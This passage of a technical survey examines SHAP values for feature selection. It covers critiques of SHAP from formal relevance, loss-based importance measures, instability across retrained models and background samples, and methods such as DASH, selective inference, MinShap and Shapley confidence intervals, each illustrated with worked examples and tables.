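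Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, give an example with two yes-or-no features, $a$ and $b$. The output is 3 whenever $a = 1$. When $a = 0$, it is 0 if $b = 0$ and 4 if $b = 1$. In the case $a = 1$, $b = 1$, fixing $a$ guarantees the output of 3, so $a$ is relevant and $b$ is irrelevant. But if all four combinations are equally common, the SHAP value of $a$ is 0 and that of $b$ is 0.5.

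Part of the problem in this example is that SHAP averages class labels, which are numbers used only as names. If the model instead outputs 1 for class 3 and 0 for any other class, $a$ gets a SHAP value of 0.5 and $b$ gets 0, as Huang and Marques-Silva would want. But the problem also occurs in models with yes-or-no outputs, where relabelling can't remove it. In the fever-and-cough model, the output for a patient with a fever but no cough is 0. The absence of a cough guarantees this output, so fever is irrelevant, yet its SHAP value is +10.

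The best answer to the criticism is that relevance identifies the features that guarantee an output, whereas a SHAP value gives a feature's contribution to the difference between that output and the average. A patient's fever can therefore have raised the predicted risk, and the absence of a cough can still have guaranteed the prediction.

For choosing features, the criticism loses much of its force, because analysts look at many cases instead of one. The full set of SHAP values for the example with outputs 0, 4 and 3 is:

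| $a$ | $b$ | Output | SHAP value of $a$ | SHAP value of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the outputs are real quantities, $b$ is rightly ranked above $a$. Its mean absolute SHAP value is 1, against 0.5 for $a$, and it alone explains 44% of the variance in the output, while $a$ explains 11%. Dropping $b$ because it is irrelevant to one prediction would be a mistake.

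A SHAP value of zero for a relevant feature is also harmless if it occurs only in some cases. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a model that outputs $x_1$ if the switch $x_3$ is 0, and $x_2$ if it is 1. When all three features are 1, the switch is relevant but has a SHAP value of zero. Its SHAP value is zero whenever $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, because switching between equal values makes no difference. When they differ, its SHAP value is 1/4 or −1/4, so the dependence plot shows that the model uses the switch.

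Irrelevant features outrank relevant ones fairly often. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute SHAP value than a relevant one for at least one prediction. This happened in about 10% of individual predictions. An irrelevant feature ranked first in 1.9% of the functions and 0.2% of the predictions.

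They also found the problem in less artificial models. In a published decision tree that diagnoses a disease from nine features, including neck stiffness and vomiting, it affected 151 of the 768 possible patients. In another tree, which judges whether fruit is ripe, it affected 82 of 486 possible inputs. These figures count every possible input equally, so the share among real patients could be higher or lower. For one patient, the absence of petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin) had a SHAP value of −0.14, although the patient's age and area of residence alone guaranteed the prediction. The absence of vomiting was relevant but had a value of only 0.04. As with the fever, the feature with the value of larger magnitude pushed against the prediction but could not change it.

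Marques-Silva and Huang reject the argument that the sign of a SHAP value explains such cases, because the irrelevant feature plays no role in keeping or changing the prediction. They also point out that early advocates of Shapley explanations promised a value of zero for any feature with no influence on a prediction. The formula guarantees zero only for a feature that adds nothing to any set of the others. The criticism is therefore right that a doctor should not use SHAP values to find out which facts about a patient settled a prediction.

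Huang and Marques-Silva disclose that NeurIPS rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023, and they encourage readers to look at the public reviews. *Communications of the ACM* accepted a revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still cites the use of Shapley values as a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

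The same group has also tried to repair SHAP. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue that the flaws are no reason to abandon Shapley values and propose a new definition of SHAP scores. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* also proposes a new definition that avoids all the known problem cases, along with changes to existing software that barely affect its speed.

Shapley values give every irrelevant feature zero if $v(S)$ is 1 when the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise, because an irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. In the fever example, the missing cough gets all the credit. But these values are never negative and don't depend on the size of the output, so a dependence plot of them would no longer show whether an effect is linear or U-shaped.

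### Measures that use the outcome

Permutation importance, LOCO and SAGE all measure directly whether a feature is useful for prediction. Permutation importance tests accuracy reliance, and LOCO tests refit reliance. A single example shows how the three differ. Let the outcome be $a$ plus noise, let $b$ have a correlation of 0.6 with $a$, and let $c$ be an independent noise feature. All three features have a variance of 1. The fitted model is $f = a + 0.08c$, so it ignores $b$ and has learned a small false effect of $c$. On new cases, the measures are approximately:

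| Measure | $a$ | $b$ (redundant) | $c$ (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value, interventional | 0.80 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value, conditional | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| LOCO | 0.64 | 0 | −0.006 |
| SAGE with conditional expectations | 0.82 | 0.18 | −0.006 |

Unlike either kind of SHAP value, all three loss-based measures show that $c$ doesn't help. SAGE still assigns importance to the redundant feature $b$. LOCO gives $a$ only 0.64, because a refitted model can recover part of $a$ from $b$. Permutation importance gives $a$ the highest score, but it has the same weakness as interventional SHAP, since it runs the model on combinations of $a$ and $b$ that may never occur.

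The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Permutation importance needs no refitting, and LOCO needs one new model per feature. A Shapley importance based on refitted models can require thousands of new models, because the number of feature sets to sample has to grow in proportion to the number of cases (Verdinelli and Wasserman).

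## Whether the same features would be chosen again

A shortlist drawn from SHAP dependence plots depends on one model fitted to one sample of cases. Another model can predict just as well and produce different plots. A new sample can also change the shortlist, because some features look useful only by chance.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.99, and the outcome is $a + b$ plus noise with variance 1. One training run produces the model $f = 2a$ and another produces $f = 2b$. Both have an expected squared error of 1.02, compared with 1.00 for the best possible model, so neither is preferable on accuracy.

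With interventional SHAP, the first model's plot for $a$ is a line with slope 2 and its plot for $b$ is flat. The second model's plots are reversed. An analyst who drops features with flat plots would drop $b$ with the first model and $a$ with the second. The table gives the mean absolute SHAP values for both models and for a third model that averages their predictions.

| | $f = 2a$ | $f = 2b$ | Average, $f = a + b$ |
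|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, $a$ | 1.60 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Interventional, $b$ | 0 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Conditional, $a$ | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Conditional, $b$ | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Conditional SHAP almost removes the difference, because it gives each feature credit for what it reveals about the other. The two features still swap order between the models, but both would stay on the shortlist.

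Many different models can have nearly the best accuracy, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Fisher and colleagues, who developed the ratio for accuracy reliance, studied whole sets of such models and found that a feature's importance can vary widely within a set.

### Why boosted trees may settle on one feature

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, propose a reason why boosted trees favour one feature from a correlated group. Each new tree fits the errors that the earlier trees left. They argue that if the first tree happens to split on $a$, the remaining errors slightly favour $a$ again, and this advantage grows over hundreds of trees.

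Two steps of a simplified boosting procedure illustrate the idea. The outcome is $a$ plus noise, $b$ has a correlation of $\rho$ with $a$, and each step fits one feature and shrinks the result by a learning rate $\eta$. After a first step on $a$, another step on $a$ would reduce the squared error in proportion to $(1-\eta)^2$, and a step on $b$ in proportion to $\rho^2(1-\eta)^2$. With a correlation of 0.9, the step on $a$ would reduce the error $1/\rho^2$, or 1.23, times as much as the step on $b$.

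But $a$ is ahead by exactly the same factor before the first step, because the outcome depends on $a$ and not on $b$. Choosing $a$ first therefore does not increase its lead. If the outcome depends equally on both features, a first step on $a$ makes $b$ the better choice for the second step, and the procedure alternates between them. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this alternation and attribute the concentration in real boosted trees to aspects of the trees that the algebra leaves out, such as threshold splits, several levels of splits and the random subset of features that each tree may use.

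The evidence for the mechanism is therefore experimental. In one test, five features had correlations of 0.9 and were equally important by construction, so each should have had 20% of the group's importance. As the researchers added trees to a single model, the leading feature's share grew. When they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the SHAP values, the share stayed flat. This fits the proposed mechanism but doesn't show which property of the trees is responsible.

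### What averaging over models achieves

The main experiment used 5,000 simulated cases with 50 features in ten groups of five. The outcome was a weighted sum of the group averages plus noise. Caraker and colleagues compared several ways of getting a SHAP ranking from XGBoost:

- One tuned model, the best of 30 with different settings.
- One very large model with about 15,000 trees.
- The average SHAP values of 30 models that differed only in their random seed.
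- DASH, their own method, which trains 200 models with random settings, discards the less accurate ones, picks a varied subset and averages its SHAP values.

They repeated everything 50 times with new data and measured stability as the average rank correlation between pairs of the resulting rankings. A score of 1 means the ranking never changes.

| Correlation within groups | One tuned model | One very large model | Average over seeds | DASH |
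|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.980 | 0.977 |

The differences look small because most of the ranking is easy. Any reasonable model can rank a group with a weight of 2 above a group with a weight of 0.1, and the instability is mostly in the order within groups. The overlap between the top five features of two repetitions is more relevant to an analyst with a shortlist. At a correlation of 0.9, this overlap was about 0.55 for the tuned model and 0.43 for the very large one, compared with 0.92 for the average over seeds and 0.86 for DASH.

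Caraker and colleagues use the very large model as their main evidence that long chains of trees cause the problem. The comparison is flawed because this model was already less stable than the others when the features were uncorrelated, so something besides first-mover bias affects it. It also predicted worse. At a correlation of 0.9, its typical error was 0.73, against 0.61 for the tuned model, and noise alone accounts for 0.5.

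They also argue that DASH and the average over seeds do equally well because both use independent models, and they treat this result as the strongest evidence for their explanation. The result is good evidence for averaging, but it is weak evidence for first-mover bias because averaging makes a ranking more stable whatever causes the models to differ.

The gain was much larger on the Breast Cancer dataset, which has 30 measurements of cell nuclei. Twenty-one pairs of them have a correlation above 0.9, since a nucleus's radius, perimeter and area are nearly the same information. The researchers kept the data fixed and changed only the random seeds used in training and tuning. Stability was 0.376 for one tuned model, 0.862 for the average over seeds and 0.925 for DASH. Choosing the best of 200 models instead of 30 lowered the single model's stability to 0.339, so a more thorough search for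 the most accurate model did not help. On the California house prices, where the features overlap less, stability was already 0.969 for one model and 0.978 for DASH.

Averaging works less well when effects are curved or features interact, which is when dependence plots are most useful. Models trained separately can learn different interactions, and averaging mixes them. In a simulation with a squared term, a product and a sine wave, at a correlation of 0.9, stability was 0.811 for one tuned model, 0.857 for the average over seeds and 0.887 for DASH.

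An analyst can draw a dependence plot from averaged SHAP values. SHAP values are linear in the model, so if the background data are the same, the averaged values are exactly the SHAP values of a model that averages the predictions. In the example with $2a$ and $2b$, the averaged model is $a + b$, and the interventional plots for $a$ and $b$ are both lines with slope 1. These plots describe the averaged model, so if a hospital uses only $2a$, they are wrong about its model.

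Averaging can also give credit to a feature that doesn't affect the outcome. Caraker and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on one feature, and added a second feature that was only correlated with the first. At a correlation of 0.9, the second feature received 6.8% of the credit from one tuned model and 8.9% from DASH. At a correlation of 0.95, its share from DASH was 17.3%.

Comparing several models can help identify which plots to distrust, even without averaging. Caraker and colleagues divide the standard deviation of a feature's SHAP values across models by the feature's mean absolute SHAP value. For the leading features in the Breast Cancer data, this ratio was about 0.9 to 1.0, so a patient's SHAP value typically varied between models by about as much as its average size.

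Averaging over models doesn't remove the variation that comes from the data. A separate experiment combined seven simulated datasets with seven training seeds. For one tuned model, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variation in feature importance and the data for 38%. With DASH, the variation was smaller, and the choice of model accounted for 16% of it and the data for 74%.

### Faithful, stable and complete

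Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can have three properties together when training can produce models that disagree about two features:

- *Faithful*: if a model gives $a$ more importance than $b$, the ranking puts $a$ above $b$.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
- *Complete*: for any two features, the ranking puts one above the other.

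The proof is short:

1. Assume that training can produce a model that gives $a$ more importance than $b$, and another that gives $b$ more importance than $a$.
2. A complete ranking has to put one of them first. Suppose it is $a$.
3. A stable ranking must also put $a$ first for the second model.
4. A ranking that is faithful to the second model must put $b$ first, which is a contradiction.

If the ranking puts $b$ first in step 2, the same argument applies to the first model. The proof holds for any importance measure and any type of model, and Caraker and colleagues have checked it in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics.

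The argument depends on the assumption in step 1, which holds for the models $2a$ and $2b$. More generally, it holds if the two features are interchangeable (swapping them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged) and the learning algorithm treats them alike. Each retraining is then equally likely to produce either order. Caraker and colleagues report that the order changed 48% of the time in the Breast Cancer data.

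One of their theorems extends this to any two features with a positive correlation within a group. Its proof relies on both orders being equally likely, which doesn't follow from correlation alone. In their simulation with one real feature and one correlated feature with no effect of its own, at a correlation of 0.9, every method ranked the two in the same order in all 50 repetitions. An analyst therefore can't assume the order of correlated features is arbitrary, and has to retrain the model to find out.

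The paper also predicts how unevenly a single boosted model will split on the features in a correlated group. It predicts that the favoured feature will be used in $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many splits as the others, where $\rho$ is the correlation, which gives 5.3 times as many at a correlation of 0.9. In tests with XGBoost, the ratio was about 2.0 for trees with one split, 1.3 for trees with three levels and 2.5 for trees with ten. The researchers describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction, and in these tests it overstated the imbalance at high correlations.

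Their solution is to give up completeness. They average over many models and report a tie when the average difference between two features is small compared with its uncertainty. If the difference in importance between two features has a mean of $\Delta$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across models, the number of models needed is about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With this many models, the average puts the features in the wrong order about 5% of the time. If $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 11 models. As $\Delta$ approaches zero, $M$ grows without limit, because averaging cannot put interchangeable features in a meaningful order. If two features tie, it is sensible to keep both on the shortlist or treat them as one.

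Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. This figure describes those datasets and doesn't follow from the theorem, which doesn't cover how often models disagree. The survey had only a 32% chance of detecting instability at its 10% threshold, so they think the true share is higher. But public datasets are not a random sample of the data that analysts use, and an unstable ranking doesn't always change a shortlist. A shortlist of the top ten features stays the same if two of them swap places.

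### Changes without retraining

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, by a separate group, also found that retraining changes which features come first. Even for one fixed model, a new sample of background cases can give different SHAP values. In one example, two explanations of the same model's refusal of the same loan application gave different main reasons. The first listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length, while the second listed savings, checking account status and credit history.

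The researchers separated the two sources on four datasets with 392 to 45,960 cases. They trained five versions of each model and explained them with the same background cases, then kept one model and explained it with five different sets of 100 background cases. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the smaller datasets, and the background sample caused more on the larger ones. This is plausible, since retrained models should differ less when they have more training data, while the background sample had 100 cases regardless of the dataset's size. Explanations of confident predictions were unstable too.

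Both the study and the work on first-mover bias conclude that the numerical distance between SHAP values is a poor measure of stability. When several features have similar values, two sets of SHAP values can be close but have different leading features. However, the study compares explanations of single predictions, and a ranking averaged over a thousand cases should change less.

In a dependence plot, changing the background sample has a limited effect on a feature with no interactions, because it only moves all the dots up or down together. For $f = 2a$ and 100 background cases, the typical shift is 0.2. Using more background cases, and the same ones for every model, removes most of this problem.

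### Testing features on the data that chose them

Retraining and averaging cannot correct a pattern that exists only in the sample. Suppose an analyst tests 100 features of pure noise, each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

and about five will pass on average. A flexible model fitted to the same cases tends to find the same accidental patterns and give those features the largest SHAP values. If the analyst then runs a regression on the top five, using the same cases, all five could have p-values below 0.05. The regression seems to confirm the SHAP ranking, but both reflect the same accidents.

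A simple correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of features that could have been selected. With 100 features, the threshold becomes 0.0005, and the chance of any false finding falls below 5%. But an analyst who reads plots considers more than 100 possibilities. Each feature's plot could have shown a line or a U, and any of the 4,950 pairs of features could have shown an interaction. It is hard to list every pattern the analyst might have noticed.

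Sample splitting avoids the problem. The analyst uses one part of the data to fit the model, draw the plots and choose the features and their shapes, then runs the second-stage analysis on the other part. The selection can be as informal as the analyst likes, but the analyst must finish it before looking at the second part. The two parts must also be independent, so the same patient can't appear in both. If five features are chosen, the significance threshold only needs to correct for those five, which gives 0.05/5 = 0.01.

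Splitting the data reduces statistical power. A test with an 80% chance of detecting an effect in the full data has only a 51% chance with half of it. Although splitting makes the p-values valid for the chosen features, a different random split can produce a different shortlist, particularly when features overlap.

### Correcting for the selection

Selective inference instead uses all the data both to choose features and to test them, and adjusts the p-value for the selection. Suppose an analyst tests a feature only if its test statistic is above 2 in absolute value. Noise alone produces such a statistic 4.55% of the time, so every feature the analyst tests has an ordinary p-value below 0.05. A statistic of 2.5 has an ordinary p-value of 0.0124. Its adjusted p-value is the probability that noise produces an absolute value of at least 2.5, given that the absolute value is above 2. That is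 0.0124/0.0455, or about 0.27.

*Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a Shapley ranking. A feature's score is the Shapley-weighted average of how much a regression's fit improves when the feature is added to a set of others. Each regression is a weighted sum of fixed bell-shaped curves, with a penalty on large coefficients whose size is chosen by cross-validation. The method keeps the $k$ features with the highest scores.

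With fixed curves, every score and every cross-validation error is a quadratic function of the recorded outcomes, so the method can calculate exactly which outcomes would have led to the same selection. To test a feature, it varies only the strength of the part of the outcome data related to that feature and keeps the rest as recorded. It then solves quadratic inequalities to find the range of strengths for which the same features and penalty would have been chosen. The p-value is the chance of a strength at least as great as the observed one, counting only strengths within that range.

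Shida and colleagues simulated data with 10 features and no real effects, generating 10,000 datasets per setting and keeping two features from each. Their method's false positive rate stayed near 5%, while the uncorrected test found too many effects. In samples of 40 cases from eight real datasets, the tested feature was significant in 18% to 96% of samples with their method, depending on the dataset, and in 1% to 71% with a Bonferroni correction that multiplied the p-value by 1,530, the number of possible selections. With 60 cases, the Bonferroni correction did slightly better on two of the eight datasets.

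The guarantee assumes that the noise is independent and normally distributed with known variance. It covers each selected feature separately, so an analyst who reports several still needs to correct for multiple testing. An analyst who tests only the highest-scoring feature must also account for that choice in the calculation.

The method also doesn't apply to the usual SHAP shortlist, because its scores measure improvement in fit and it needs regressions simple enough for the quadratic inequalities. Shida and colleagues note that the selection event is often hard to calculate for random forests and neural networks. An exact calculation must also go through every set of features.

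### Using the smallest contribution

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) changes how Shapley's formula combines a feature's contributions. Its example is a chain in which $X_1$ causes $X_2$, $X_2$ causes $X_3$, and $X_3$ causes the outcome. Each link adds independent noise with a variance of 1. Once $X_3$ is known, the other two features give no further information about the outcome. The table shows how much of the outcome's variance each feature explains, depending on when it is added. A feature comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so those columns count double in the average.

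| Feature | Arrives first | Arrives second | Arrives last | Average (Shapley) | Smallest (MinShap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 0 after $X_2$, 0 after $X_3$ | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| $X_2$ | 2 | 1 after $X_1$, 0 after $X_3$ | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| $X_3$ | 3 | 2 after $X_1$, 1 after $X_2$ | 1 | 1.83 | 1 |

The Shapley average gives credit to all three features. The smallest contribution is above zero only for $X_3$, the only feature a model still needs when it has the other two.

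MinShap works if a feature that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set. Zheng and Raskutti derive this condition by assuming that the outcome doesn't cause any of the features and that effects never cancel by coincidence and hide a real connection (faithfulness).

The condition fails in some of the cases that dependence plots are meant to reveal. Let the outcome be $ab$ plus noise, where $a$ and $b$ are independent with mean zero. Under squared error, knowing either feature alone doesn't improve the best prediction, so each one's smallest contribution is zero. MinShap would discard both, although together they explain everything but the noise. The diabetes example breaks the assumption about causes, because diabetes raises the glucose level. Breakfast adds nothing alone but a lot once the glucose level is known, so MinShap would discard it too.

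In practice, the method samples random orders, refits a model at every step and compares the smallest contribution with a threshold. With 50 orders and 20 features, this means fitting 1,000 models. Zheng and Raskutti tested it on four simulated models with 3,000 cases, 20 features and 100 repetitions, using XGBoost. They measured stability with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two selections share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

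| Simulated outcome | MinShap | LOCO | LOCO with stability selection | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear terms and products | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Curves and products | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Products that switch on and off | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Logistic | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

MinShap was more stable than LOCO in every case, and it also selected features more accurately. The lasso was often the most stable of all, but it chose the wrong features whenever the outcome was strongly nonlinear, so stability does not guarantee that the selected features are correct.

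Stability selection repeats a selection method on random halves of the data and keeps the features that it picks in at least, say, 80% of the runs. With this addition, LOCO was about as stable as MinShap, but MinShap was much faster. Stability selection can drop both of two interchangeable features, because if half of the runs pick $a$ and the other half pick $b$, neither reaches 80%. Grouping the two beforehand avoids this.

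With small samples, MinShap misses many real features, and LOCO does better. A short, stable list can still leave out features that help the prediction. In the California housing data, MinShap selected the same three features in all five training folds, but a random forest using them had a squared error about 8% higher than one using LOCO's seven (0.346 against 0.320).

### Confidence intervals for an importance score

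*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* gives confidence intervals for a conditional version of SAGE, so an analyst can see how precisely the data determine a feature's importance. This version measures how much a feature helps to reconstruct the model's own predictions, averaged over all sets of other features.

The method uses cross-fitting, a form of sample splitting. It divides the cases into three parts, uses two to estimate how the features depend on each other, and scores the cases in the third. It then rotates the parts so that every case gets a score. The importance is the average score, and the spread of the scores determines the width of the interval. The method assumes that its estimate of the dependence between features is accurate enough and that the scores have finite variance.

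In 100 simulated datasets of 500 cases with five independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage for those two fell to 73% and 68%, and a larger sample did not fix this. Coverage also fell, to 80% and 88%, when the method assumed the wrong kind of dependence between two features. The paper recommends grouping features with correlations of about 0.9 or more, or using a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the cases.

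An interval above zero is a weak reason to keep a feature, because conditional scores also assign importance to features that the function does not use. In a simulation with $f = 2x_1 + x_3$, where $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$, the conditional intervals for $x_2$ excluded zero in all 60 repetitions. An interventional version of the method flagged $x_2$ in only 5% of them.

The intervals also treat the model as fixed, so they show how much the score would change with new cases but not how much it could change if the model were retrained. A feature that the model has fitted to noise still has a score above zero, and with enough cases its interval will exclude zero. In the paper's two applications, to concrete strength and California house prices, all eight features in each dataset were significant after a Bonferroni correction, so the test would not have shortened either list.
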